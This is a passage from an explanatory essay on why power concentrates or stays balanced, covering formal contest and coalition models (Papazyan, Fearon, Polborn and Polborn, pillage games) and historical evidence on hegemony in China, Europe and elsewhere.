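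An actor far behind its rivals lets its power decay, because a small increase would hardly change its odds of winning and a large one would take too many resources. The decay widens the gap and makes catching up even less attractive, a pattern called the discouragement effect. The leader also gains less from building as its rivals fade, but with three or more contenders, the stronger of any two always gains more from an extra unit of power. If three contenders' chances of winning, q, are 50, 30 and 20 percent, this gain, measured by q(1 − q), is 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16. The strong therefore pull ahead even if they build power no more efficiently than the weak.

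In the basic version of the model, winning one conflict does not make the next easier to win, because the winner consumes the prize and gains no power from it. Power concentrates only because some contenders keep investing and others stop. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes would become more likely if victories also brought power.

In Hirshleifer's paradox the weak fight harder, while here they give up. Much of the difference comes from the formula. In the ratio form with m = 1, the first few units of strength are the most valuable, so a weak side always has reason to fight. In the difference form, those units are worth very little to someone far behind. Papazyan says that other formulas give the same results if they share a few mild properties. One is that, for any contender who isn't the strongest, each extra unit of strength is worth more than the last. The ratio form lacks that property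 when m is 1 or less. The disagreement is about whether a small force is worth having, and the answer probably differs between a guerrilla war and an election.

### Equality, oligarchy or dictatorship

Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable, in the sense that society returns to them after a small disturbance.

- **Equality:** everyone holds the maximum, or nobody holds any power.
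- **Oligarchy:** several contenders hold the maximum and the rest hold nothing.
- **Dictatorship:** one contender holds power and the rest hold none. For want of close rivals, the dictator may settle below the maximum.

The same society can reach any of the three outcomes, depending on its starting position. In a simulated society of three contenders, all three rose to the maximum when they started close together. When two started well ahead of the third, they drove each other upwards while the third gave up. When one started far ahead of both others, it became dictator.

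Contenders stay equal at full strength only if each finds the last unit of power worth its upkeep. Among N equals, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the rate λq(1 − q) becomes (N − 1)λ/N². This rate must exceed the marginal cost of upkeep, which is the cost of replacing the last bit of power lost to decay. In one of the simulations, λ is 4 and the marginal cost is 0.3. With two contenders, the rate is 1 and equality is secure. With 12, it is 44/144, or 0.306, which is barely enough. With 13, it is 48/169, or 0.284, and equality fails.

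When 13 actors have equal power, each has less than an 8 percent chance of winning. With so many competitors, a little more power hardly improves that chance, so they all begin to let their power decline. Any who happen to be slightly stronger have slightly more reason to maintain theirs, and the differences grow.

Oligarchs avoid the crowding because they mainly face one another. If the maximum is high enough to make the powerless negligible, an oligarchy can last under the same condition, with N replaced by the number of oligarchs. On the same figures, up to 12 oligarchs could stay in power over a very large population. Nothing in the model pushes such a group towards a single ruler. So even if Papazyan is right that power collects in a few hands, the process can stop with several actors in power rather than one.

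If contests become more decisive, with λ doubling to 8, equality can survive among as many as 25 contenders, because falling slightly behind does a contender more harm. In a society that is already unequal, though, a higher λ makes the strong pull away sooner.

A dictator needs more power in a larger society because each powerless person has a tiny chance of winning, and these chances add up. If the marginal cost of upkeep is constant, a dictator who is still below the maximum power holds (ln 10)/λ more power with ten times as many subjects, or about 0.58 units more at λ = 4.

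### The narrow corridor

The model extends earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who studied a contest between two players, the state and civil society. If the two start closely matched, competition makes both stronger and keeps them in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson call this set of starting positions the "narrow corridor". If they start outside it, one side gives up and the other dominates.

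In their version, as Papazyan describes it, a player below a certain level of power needs extra resources to build more, which gives stronger players an advantage. A despot also ends up with less power than a state that has to compete with an active society. Papazyan finds that neither feature is essential, since one contender can dominate without that advantage, and dictators of large societies can be as strong as the model allows. Competition still keeps two players inside the corridor, but the greater change is that the corridor narrows and eventually closes as more players join.

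Papazyan concludes that a few people will end up holding power in large societies unless something outside the contest prevents it, and presents this as a foundation for Michels's iron law. The mathematics supports a more limited conclusion.

Most importantly, the model assumes that the prize stays the same size however many people compete for it. An appendix to the paper drops this assumption and finds that equality can survive in a society of any size if the prize grows fast enough. On the figures used above, 100 equals would need a prize only about 7.6 times as large as two would, though there are fifty times as many of them. If the prize grows in proportion to the number of contenders, equality gets easier to sustain as their number grows, so equality that holds between two will hold among any number. Papazyan accepts that output per person doesn't seem to depend systematically on population,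 so a proportional prize seems like the natural case.

Each generation in the model also cares only about itself. Adding a little foresight doesn't change the result, but if the players are very patient, the only stable outcome is for all of them to be equal and at full strength. Building up power is a burden for a limited time, but the benefits last indefinitely, so every player finds it worthwhile.

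Equality without power is another exception. Under the model's conditions, a society in which nobody holds any power becomes more stable as it grows, because anyone who began competing for power would have so little to gain. With the costs used in the simulation, this equality is stable in any society of four or more members. A large population undermines equality among the strong but does not by itself produce a dictator.

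Finally, the contenders in the model always act alone, although thirteen people who can't keep up with a leader individually might be able to if they worked together. Papazyan leaves both coalitions and fitting the model to data for later work.

### Giving up everything in small slices

The weak in Papazyan's model stop competing because it is no longer worthwhile. A state can also lose everything while it could still fight with a fair chance of winning. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) shows how a series of individually rational concessions can lead to this.

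In one model, two states share a territory. In each period, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and ends with one of them taking everything. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, because it needs time to turn new land into soldiers. Its best policy is to demand as much land as it can without making state 2 prefer war.

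Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Holding all the land for a year is worth 1, and each state values next year at 90 percent of this year, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. Fighting a war lowers state 2's payoff by 1. If state 2 holds half the land, it has an even chance of winning the 10, so it values war at 5 minus 1, or 4.

Now state 1 demands 1 percent of the territory. If state 2 concedes, it keeps 49 percent of the land this year, which is worth 0.49. It could still fight next year with a 49 percent chance of winning, an option that will be worth 3.9 then, or 3.51 today. Together these are worth 4, the same as going to war now, so state 2 may as well concede. A year later, the same calculation applies to the next 1 percent. After forty years, state 2 holds 10 percent of the land and its expected losses from a war would equal its expected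 gains, so it gives up the rest.

State 2 made no mistake at any step, and it did no worse overall than if it had fought at the start. It would have got 5 instead of 4 if the original border had lasted, but it had no way to make state 1 stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called taking a little at a time "salami tactics". In Fearon's formula, the size of each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war to state 2 and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. Doubling the cost of war doubles the slice. If state 2 values next year at 95 percent of this year, each slice is only a quarter of 1 percent of c, so patience slows the loss but does not prevent it.

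The outcome changes if land has less effect on the odds of winning a war. Fearon measures this effect by b, the slope of the winning chance near an equal division of land. In the example, b is 1. If b is 0.5, a state with 60 percent of the land has only a 55 percent chance of winning. A shrinking state then loses land faster than fighting strength, so war becomes more attractive to it relative to living on what it has left. With the other numbers unchanged, the border settles where state 1 has 70 percent of the land and state 2 has 30 percent. If state 1 starts with 90 percent, it has to give land back, because state 2 would otherwise fight.

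Fearon calls this situation defence dominance. Under offence dominance, where b is above 1, small gains bring large military advantages, and the state that is ahead usually eliminates or nearly eliminates the other. The dividing line is again 1, and b equals m if the chance of winning follows the ratio form. State 1 makes all the offers in the model, but Fearon shows that the same pattern holds under any bargaining procedure that lets both states fight in every period, provided that the border keeps moving in one direction. He suggests that the pattern might also apply to firms that threaten each other with price wars, or to parties negotiating over an electoral system that will decide their future strength.

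These concessions keep the peace only if each can be made small enough for state 2 to tolerate. If the next piece of land lies across a mountain range, taking it may abruptly improve state 1's odds of winning a war. State 2 may then prefer to fight at once, because state 1 cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

The model also implies that a very weak state should give up without fighting, but in 1939 Finland fought the Soviet Union and Poland fought Germany, with little prospect of winning alone. Fearon suggests that states like these may fight to build a reputation, because their leaders have different interests from their citizens, or in the hope that other great powers will come to their aid.

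## Why do the weaker not combine against the strongest?

A weak state that fights a strong one often hopes for allies, with some reason. As long as the strongest actor holds less than half of all power, the others combined are stronger, so they could let it grow to 49 percent and still stop it. This is the most general objection to the idea that one actor will end up with everything.

But the others have to want to combine. Each must consider what will happen after they win, when one of the allies will be the strongest actor left. That ally may promise restraint, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. In Fearon's model this commitment problem arose between enemies, but it can be just as serious between allies.

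### Allies who would turn on each other

The economists Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a theory on this worry in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). It describes a small ruling group, such as a junta, with no law above it. The members share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any coalition stronger than everyone outside it can always remove the outsiders, and its members can then do the same to one another.

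Suppose three members have 40, 35 and 25 units of power. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The member with 25 therefore refuses to join anyone, and the member with 35 refuses to join the one with 40. Because the members don't trust each other, no pair forms and all three stay in power. The exception is when two members are exactly equal. If the powers are 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker members can remove the strongest and share the benefits equally, since neither can overpower the other.

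In a group of four, distrust can protect the leader from an alliance that would certainly win. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of a junta whose members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have 21 units between them, just enough to remove the leader. But the member with 11 could then remove the other two, who have only 10 between them, so those two refuse to join. The leader can't remove anyone either. Removing even the weakest member would leave it with 20 units against 18, enough to remove everyone else, so nobody will help it.

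If the powers are instead 20, 9, 8 and 4, the leader is as strong as before, and so are the other three combined. But after a victory, the strongest of the three would have 9 units against the other two's 12, and no two of them would trust each other enough to attack the third. All three can therefore safely join the attack, and the leader falls. Under these rules, the weaker members combine only if they would be in balance without the leader.

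### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn keep most of this set-up but limit it to three members and make two changes. First, the stronger side no longer wins for certain. Its probability of winning follows the ratio form, so the exponent m again measures how decisive superior strength is. Second, a member can start a fight alone, and the third member can then join either side or stay out. The losers of any fight lose everything.

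If only two members are left, they fight unless m is exactly 1. The stronger one attacks if m is above 1 and the weaker one if m is below 1, because the attacker's chance of winning everything is higher than its share in peace. So once fighting begins among the three, it continues until one member holds all the power.

Part of the original objection still holds. When m is above 1, two members whom the third attacks together will always defend themselves together, and a leader with less than half the power never wants to fight them both. At m = 2, a leader with 40 units would have only a 31 percent chance against the other 60, so it does better to keep its 40 percent share. But conflict can begin in other ways, and this undermines the peace.

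Three equal members, for example, are never safe. At m = 2, any two of them have an 80 percent chance of beating the third. They know they will then fight each other on even terms, so each has a 40 percent chance of ending up with everything. That is worth more than keeping a one-third share for certain, so they form the coalition.

The group with 40, 35 and 25 units, which was stable when the stronger side always won, is unstable at m = 2. The two strongest gain by attacking the weakest together, with a 90 percent chance of winning. Allowing for the later fight between them, the leader has a 51 percent chance of ending up with everything and the middle member has a 39 percent chance, compared with their peacetime shares of 40 and 35 percent. The middle member would prefer to join the weakest in attacking the leader, but the weakest won't agree, because its chance of ending up with everything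 would be 23 percent, slightly less than its present share of 25 percent. Balancing would require the two weaker members to combine against the leader, but the middle member joins the leader instead.

At m = 5, no two of these three would agree to attack the third. But the middle member can still start a war by attacking the leader alone, and the weakest will then have to fight whoever wins. If the weakest stays out, it will probably face the leader, and its chance of final victory is 11 percent. If it joins the attack, it will probably face the middle member, and its chance is 14 percent. It therefore joins, although it would have preferred to keep its 25 percent share in peace, and the middle member's chance of taking everything rises to 75 percent. Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War began somewhat like this, with Austria and Serbia drawing in larger powers that would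 not have started the war themselves.

The leader can also defeat its rivals one at a time if the second-strongest stays out of the first fight. Suppose the powers are 49, 36 and 15, and m is 1.6. When the leader attacks the weakest, the second-strongest does better by staying out, because it avoids the risk of dying in that fight and the weakest might win and be easier to beat. The leader's chance of ending up with everything is 54 percent. The leader gains from such attacks only when m is between about 1.2 and 2. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in the Roman triumvirate of Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest, in 36 BC while Antony stood aside, and later defeated Antony.

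Few divisions of power withstand all these dangers. In those that do, the two weaker members together tend to be barely stronger than the leader, and a division that is stable at one level of decisiveness may fail at another. Above m = 20, practically no divisions are stable. There is some reason to doubt that last result. At m = 20, in the group with 40, 35 and 25 units, the weakest member has a 0.12 percent chance of final victory if it joins the attack on the leader and a 0.015 percent chance if it stays out. The middle member has to rely on the weakest to act on that difference, because without the weakest member's help, the attack has only about a 6 percent chance of bringing the middle member to power. A real politician might well decide not to risk so much on the calculations of someone who is almost certain to lose either way.

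The model also leaves out the damage done by war. This damage can keep the last two members at peace, but it may make things worse for the third. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, the powers are 50, 40 and 10, and m is 2.2. If fighting destroys nothing, nobody attacks. If each fight destroys part of the prize, and close fights destroy the most, a war between the two strongest would destroy about 38 percent of it, so neither would start one. The leader can therefore attack the weakest member, which destroys only about 3 percent. The middle member can let this happen without fear of being next, so the group shrinks from three to two and stops there.

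### The Soviet succession, 1924 to 1930

When Lenin died in 1924, the seven members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, formally shared the leadership of the Soviet Union. They were Stalin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and none was strong enough to push the rest aside. As Polborn and Polborn tell it, Stalin first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev to keep Trotsky, the apparent heir, from taking over. In 1925 and 1926 he broke with these two and defeated them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Trotsky lost his position soon afterwards, and the government expelled him from the country in 1929. Stalin then turned on his three remaining allies and had removed them from the Politburo by the end of 1930. Tomsky later killed himself to escape arrest, and Stalin had the other five killed.

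The first theory does not easily explain why five men in turn helped Stalin before he removed them. If everyone looks ahead and the stronger side always wins, power should move to its final holders in one step, because nobody would join an attack that leads to their own removal. In Polborn and Polborn's model, such a series of alliances can happen without anyone making a mistake, since a partner who expects to fight Stalin later may still think his chances are good enough.

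It's also possible that they did make a mistake. Polborn and Polborn remark that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the strongest member. Both theories assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, but people who misjudge this will combine against the wrong person. Trotsky allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, but by then Zinoviev had lost control of the Leningrad party organisation, his main source of strength.

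The contenders' relative strength also changed between rounds, whereas the model assumes that it stays constant. As general secretary, Stalin had great influence over party appointments, and each defeated rival left posts that he could fill with his own supporters. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* considers coalitions whose members' power changes with their share of the resources, and finds that in some cases such coalitions can no longer enforce their own agreements. Polborn and Polborn chose the Politburo because it has the features they wanted to explain, so this single case illustrates their model but can't test it.

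### Divisions that nobody can profitably upset

The loser in a junta is out for good, whereas a defeated state more often loses a province, which the victors have to agree on how to share. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that each hold some amount of a divisible resource, which they both want and fight with. No outside authority enforces their agreements. They concluded that a balance of power can protect every state's sovereignty in at least one imaginary world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

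Ordeshook, Niou and Rose separated two things that people often mean by a balance of power. A system is stable in the first sense if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, and requires that states' shares of resources change only because some economies grow faster than others. The weaker condition is enough to rule out dominance by a single actor, since states may win and lose territory for centuries without any of them being able to overrule the rest.

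In the Niou and Ordeshook model, resource stability requires one state to hold exactly half of all resources. The others combined are only as strong as it is, so neither side can defeat the other. None of the others will help it grow, because with more than half it could defeat the state that helped it. A threatened state can therefore save itself by doing the reverse of balancing and giving the strongest state enough to reach half. If three states hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all resources and the two larger ones are about to divide up the smallest, the smallest can give the leader 10 percent of the total. The leader then has half and nothing more to gain from the attack, so its rise stops there and the smallest state survives with 15 percent.

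The economist James Jordan reached a similar answer by treating wealth as votes. In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2003), any coalition with more than half of the wealth can take everything. A division of wealth is completely safe from attack only if one player owns everything or two players own half each. Jordan also identified a larger set of divisions that foresight can protect, in which either one player has half the wealth or the wealth is split equally among a number of players that is a power of two.

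Four equal players are safer than three. With three, two can rob the third and have half each, which nobody can undo. With four, three could rob the fourth and have a third each, but two of them could then rob their partner. Whoever expects to be that partner will side with the original victim, which leaves two players against two, and the attack fails.

*Pillage and property* (2006) allows smaller robberies, in which a coalition has to be stronger only than its victims and everyone else may stand aside. One state holding half is then not enough for stability. With shares of 50, 35 and 15 percent, for example, the second state can rob the third. Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, restates Jordan's theorem that in this case a division can be stable only if every player's share is everything, nothing, or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, as with 50, 25 and 25 percent. Jung then added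 distance, so that allies have to gather in one region before they can combine their strength. This changes the results for short-sighted players, and with four players and two regions no stable set exists. Players who look ahead, however, settle on the same divisions of wealth as before.

These results depend on how wealth turns into power. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) shows that under fairly mild assumptions three players have at most 15 stable divisions, and sometimes none. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) shows that stable sets can also fail to exist when players differ in inborn strength.

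Balance without a dominant actor is possible in theory, but the balances in Jordan's models require resources to be divided in exact fractions, which ordinary economic growth would upset within a year. A leader whose share rises from 50 to 51 percent can take everything. Real conquest is slow, costly and uncertain, which probably protects states more than any exact division of their resources.

### Leaving the work to others

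Even allies who trust one another may free-ride, like the group members in Hausken's model. Suppose that ten states would each lose 10 units if a leader came to dominate them. A state that opposes the leader gives up 3 units and makes successful resistance 10 percentage points more likely. This reduces its own expected loss by only 1 unit, so it doesn't join in, although joining would reduce the group's total expected loss by 10 units. If all ten states reason this way, none resists. If there were only two states, and each could raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points, joining in would reduce a state's expected loss by 5 units, more than the 3 it gives up, so both would resist.

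Free-riding therefore gets worse as the opposition splits into more, smaller parts. A hundred actors with half a percent of all power each may be easier to defeat than two with 25 percent each, though their total strength is the same. The commitment problem doesn't follow this pattern, because it depends on whether one ally would be much stronger than the others after the victory. In a coalition of many small members, perhaps none would be.

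The two problems also need different remedies. A state that free-rides wants the alliance to win and will join if someone pays it or punishes it for staying away. A state that is afraid of its partner may not want the alliance to win at all, and a subsidy won't help unless it is large enough to make up for the danger.

### Alliances on land and at sea

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of European history in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005). They found that the great powers did not generally ally against whichever state was strongest, but strongly tended to ally against the leading land power once it held about a third or more of the system's military capabilities. A third is well short of half, so at least some of them acted while the other states combined were still stronger than the leader.

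In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson found that coalitions against the leading naval power were much rarer than those against the leading land power. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States held the naval lead in turn. As naval strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became even fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it.

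Levy and Thompson explain this by what armies and navies can do. A large army next door can take a country's territory, whereas a navy can't occupy the interior, and the leading sea powers mostly wanted access to markets. If this is right, states respond to the threat of conquest more than to strength as such. Some sea powers may instead have been too strong or too far away to challenge, and counts of alliances can't easily show which explanation is correct. Those counts also miss states that balanced by building up their own forces. Still, the land record alone makes it hard to argue that the weak never combine in time, and the naval record suggests that an actor can gain a very large lead without provoking them if its strength doesn't seem to threaten their survival.

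### Foragers and would-be chiefs

Some of the most effective coalitions on record have formed in societies without government. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of dozens of small societies and argued that their members were equal because they worked to stay equal. When someone tried to give orders or take more than his share, the others criticised him, laughed at him, ignored him or moved away. If he became violent and nothing else worked, they might kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

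The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari routinely belittled a hunter's catch. One man told him that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so they call his meat worthless to cool his heart. Lee also recorded how the community killed /Twi, who had himself killed several people. They ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears, sharing the responsibility.

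Foragers face fewer obstacles to combining against a strong member than a junta does. The strongest man in a band is not much stronger than the next, and a weak man can kill him in his sleep with a poisoned arrow. Whoever helps to remove a bully therefore has little chance of taking his place, so the others needn't fear their ally. Mockery takes almost no effort or risk, so people have less reason to leave it to someone else. Everyone also knows everyone, so a bid for power is hard to hide. But Boehm's cases are mostly societies that had stayed egalitarian, so they are better evidence of how such coalitions work than of how often they fail.

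### What lets a coalition hold

Larger societies rarely have all these advantages, but they can sometimes supply the missing ones. The greatest obstacle in the theory is an ally who would become too strong. Polborn and Polborn mention that Fan (2019) extends the 2008 theory by letting members destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. Suppose the stronger side always wins in the group with 40, 35 and 25 units. If the middle member gives up 10 units, it and the weakest member will have 25 each, enough together to beat the leader's 40. Neither could then remove the other, so each would get half of the benefits, which is more than the middle member's original 35 percent.

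This works only if the partner can see that the power is gone and can't come back quickly. Scrapping warships reassures a partner more than promising not to use them, but it does little to reassure if the state's shipyards could replace them within months. The partners also need time to carry out the exchange before the leader passes the halfway mark. The European powers often had years to watch an army grow and negotiate an alliance against it, but a coalition facing a faster rise would have to be ready beforehand.

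## How often has one state come to dominate its region?

Most of the evidence on alliances against the strongest state comes from Europe, and Europe may be unusual. In several other regions, one state ruled for centuries at a time. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) added up the years that a single state ruled in three of these regions.

| Region | Period | Years covered | Years of division | Share under one state |
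|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to 2013 CE | 2,234 | 630 | 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 1,617 | 205 | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 1,201 | 190 | 84% |

They add that Rome ruled the Mediterranean for about four centuries from 27 BCE. They name two large exceptions, Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire and India, where no state held the whole region for long.

Taken together, the three regions had a hegemon for 80 percent of the years in the table. This apparently high base rate depends heavily on when the count begins and ends.

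### How dates and borders affect the count

All three periods begin in the year when a hegemon took over, and those for Egypt and Persia also end when the last one fell, so they leave out any years of division before or after. China's period starts in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered its last rival. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, describes the five centuries before that as a contest among many states, usually with several great powers. If the count starts in 771 BCE, when the earlier Chou dynasty lost its capital and its hold over the other states, China's share falls from 72 to 58 percent.

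Leaving out the exceptions has an even larger effect. Adding Europe since 395 CE and India from 550 BCE to 1800 CE, and treating both as divided throughout, lowers the combined share from 80 to 45 percent. The true figure would be a little higher, since both regions had short periods of near-unity. Some of the errors understate the share instead. For example, Levine and Modica count China as divided from 220 to 589, although the Jin dynasty reunited it for a few decades from 280.

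The thousands of years in the record are also not independent pieces of evidence, because a dynasty that rules one year will almost certainly rule the next. The 1,617 years of Egyptian history contain only three hegemonies and two gaps.

Borders are a harder problem than dates, because any state dominates a region drawn around its own territory. Levine and Modica treat the island of Britain as a region and England as its hegemon since 1066, although Scotland was a separate kingdom until 1707. In a footnote, they call present-day Western Europe a de facto hegemony. They also extend the hegemony of the eastern Roman Empire, or Byzantium, to 814. But Wilkinson's *The Power Configurations of the Central Civilization/World System in the Eighth Century* (2022) finds three great powers in Europe and the Middle East in the year 700. By then the Arabs had taken Egypt, Syria and Carthage from Byzantium,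 which was also paying tribute to Bulgaria.

China also looks less dominant when the region includes its neighbors. In his 1999 study, Wilkinson classified all of East Asia, including Korea, Mongolia and Vietnam, every 25 years. He distinguished hegemony, in which other states obey the leader, from unipolarity, in which there is only one great power but the others resist or ignore it. Levine and Modica count the whole Ming dynasty, from 1368 to 1644, as a hegemony, but of Wilkinson's nine classifications between 1375 and 1575, only the one for 1425 is hegemonic. Six are unipolar and two are bipolar. One of the bipolar dates is 1450, the year after the Oirat Mongols captured the Ming emperor. Over the three thousand years he studied, Wilkinson found no normal arrangement. *The Far Eastern World Political System* also codes this region, and there unipolarity is the most common structure. So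 China often had no equal in East Asia but could not always get its way.

### Why complete victories last

Levine and Modica explain the long hegemonies with a model that relies mostly on luck. Two societies divide a fixed number of pieces of land, and each piece adds to its owner's strength. In any period, at most one piece changes hands. Outsiders, who are safe behind seas or mountains, add the same amount of strength to both sides. A society has an appreciable chance of losing a piece unless the ratio of its total strength to its opponent's exceeds some threshold. Above that threshold, the chance shrinks rapidly.

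Suppose two societies divide ten pieces of land, each worth one unit of power, and the outsiders add one unit to each side. A society with nine pieces has 10 units against 2, a ratio of 5. A society with all ten has 11 against 1, a ratio of 11. Suppose also that the threshold is a ratio of 5, and that the chance of losing a piece is 10 percent per period up to the threshold and halves with each point above it. The border then wanders back and forth until one side holds everything. That side's chance of losing a piece drops to about 0.16 percent per period, so it typically keeps all ten for hundreds of periods. In the long run, one society or the other holds all the land 93 percent of the time.

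This changes quickly as outsiders get stronger. If they add two units to each side, the hegemon's ratio is only 12 to 2, its chance of losing a piece is 5 percent, and hegemony prevails 31 percent of the time. If they add two and a half units, the hegemon is no safer than anyone else, and hegemony prevails 18 percent of the time, which is no more than its share of the eleven possible ways to divide the land.

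In this simple version, a society with nine pieces is as likely to lose one as to gain one, so its lead does not help it grow. Hegemony is common here only because a complete victory is hard to reverse, so a long record of hegemony is weak evidence that having power helps a state gain more. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Intervention and Peace*, instead assume that each gain makes the next more likely, and one side then wins sooner.

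When the two societies differ, the one that draws more power from each piece of land will be hegemon most of the time. In Levine and Modica's account, the winning institutions maximise the power of the state, and they bring high taxes and low welfare. Such a hegemon usually falls to an opponent whose followers fight for a time with unusual devotion, as the Mongols did under Genghis Khan. In the model, these conquerors' empires are short-lived because the followers' descendants prefer to spend the revenue on themselves.

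### Outsiders who help the weaker side

India and Europe were exceptions, according to Levine and Modica, because they had strong outsiders. The Vikings, and later England, could interfere on the continent while the sea protected them at home, and England regularly backed the weaker side. Invaders from Central Asia repeatedly attacked India across mountains and deserts that no Indian army crossed successfully in the other direction. Levine and Modica use population to compare the outsiders' strength. Scandinavia had about 5 percent as many people as continental Europe, England about 8 percent, and Central Asia about 5 percent as many as India. Mongolia, by contrast, had less than half a percent as many as China.

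This comparison fits the theory, but it covers just four pairs, with figures from dates as far apart as 1000 and 1820. The Central Asian figure combines an estimate of Afghanistan's population in 1820 with a ratio from 1950. Population is also a poor measure of the military strength of horsemen. The Mongols, the smallest of the four groups relative to their neighbour, had conquered all of China by 1279, and the Manchus took over in 1644. Outsiders can evidently create a hegemony as well as prevent one. Levine and Modica count the dynasties that these outsiders founded as hegemonies, and those dynasties account for 22 percent of China's years under one state.

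*Intervention and Peace* applies the same idea to recent wars. Levine and Modica argue that foreign help for the losing side prolonged the Vietnam War and the conflict between Israel and its neighbours for decades, whereas wars without such help tend to end in about five years. One of their examples of a war without outside intervention is the Second World War, even though the United States came to the aid of countries that Germany had already defeated or besieged.

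Balance may not need outsiders. In *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024) model groups whose chance of starting a war depends on their strength. Wars are rare in the model, and the system spends almost all its time in the arrangement least likely to produce one. If the strong start most wars, that arrangement is hegemony, because the hegemon has nobody left to attack and its subjects seldom rebel. If the weak start most wars, perhaps because they have little to lose, the arrangement is equality, because no group is weaker than the others. How much strength helps in battle affects only how long the system takes to reach that arrangement. The result requires that even a group with nothing has some chance of winning something back, which Tullock's ratio formula rules out and Hirshleifer's difference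 formula allows.

### Balances and hegemonies outside Europe

Political scientists long assumed that balance was the normal condition of any group of independent states, and they drew most of their evidence from modern Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested this assumption with eight cases from elsewhere, including the Middle East under Assyria; Greece and Persia; the rise of Rome; ancient India and China; the Americas from 1400 to 1800; and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if some of its neighbours remain independent, as the Parthians did from Rome. They found that hegemony was the outcome "over and over again" in these cases.

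Besides free-riding and misjudging which state is the real danger, Kaufman and colleagues give several other reasons why balancing might fail. States may fail to copy the reforms that made a rival strong, because those reforms take money and privileges from powerful people at home. An ambitious state can buy off members of an alliance one by one, and can bribe officials within a single enemy state. Conquest also adds more to a state's strength if that state has learned to tax and govern the territory it takes.

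Eight cases cannot establish a base rate, especially when several are famous for the empires that emerged. The editors therefore also used a larger dataset covering most of the known history of state systems. Balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were about equally common in it, which is close to the 45 percent found when India and Europe are added to Levine and Modica's regions. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* that the evidence contradicts any theory of a general tendency towards balance. The evidence gives no more support to a general tendency towards hegemony.

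*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post that summarises a review of four books on the subject, rejects the strong versions of this older theory but says there is a case for a weak one. In that version, states try to balance, but their efforts do not necessarily produce a balance.

### Qin's success and four failures in Europe

China before 221 BCE resembled early modern Europe in many ways. According to Wilkinson, the old Chou lands contained about 170 states in 722 BCE, ten of which were more important than the rest and roughly equal to each other in strength. They made alliances, fought over territory and absorbed their smaller neighbours. By the fourth century BCE, seven large states dominated the region, and Qin, in the far west, was not obviously the strongest.

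The political scientist Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China in Kaufman and colleagues' book, attributes Qin's victory to reform and ruthless diplomacy. From the 350s BCE, the minister Shang Yang tied rank and land to success in battle and had the state tax and conscript peasant households directly. Qin's rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals. It then conquered the other six states between 230 and 221 BCE, ending with Qi, which had not intervened to help the others.

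Hui argues that European rulers who wanted larger armies more often borrowed money, hired mercenaries and sold public offices, which raised forces quickly but left the state weaker. The Habsburg emperor Charles V and his heirs ruled Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and much of Italy and received silver from the Americas, yet the Spanish crown defaulted on its debts three times between 1557 and 1596. France allied itself with the Ottoman sultan against Charles. A century later, Louis XIV of France had the largest army in Europe and fought two long wars against coalitions that included England, the Dutch and Austria. He kept some of his gains but did not dominate the continent.

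Napoleon and Hitler came much closer. In 1812 Napoleon ruled or was allied with nearly all the mainland states west of Russia, and Hitler was in a similar position at the end of 1941. Both then failed to defeat Russia, and neither could reach his enemy across the sea. The German historian Ludwig Dehio, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, argued that Europe kept its balance of power because new powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest. If the region is defined as ending at the Russian border, both Napoleon and Hitler count as short-lived hegemons.

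Hui does not think either region was bound to end as it did, since the same pressures can lead to balance or domination, depending on the strategies states choose. Europe's record of division is also shorter than it seems. The Chinese states competed for 550 years before Qin conquered them all, while the modern European system is a little over five centuries old. An observer in China in 240 BCE could have pointed to a longer history of division than Europe has now, but Qin completed its conquest within twenty years.

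### Distance and terrain

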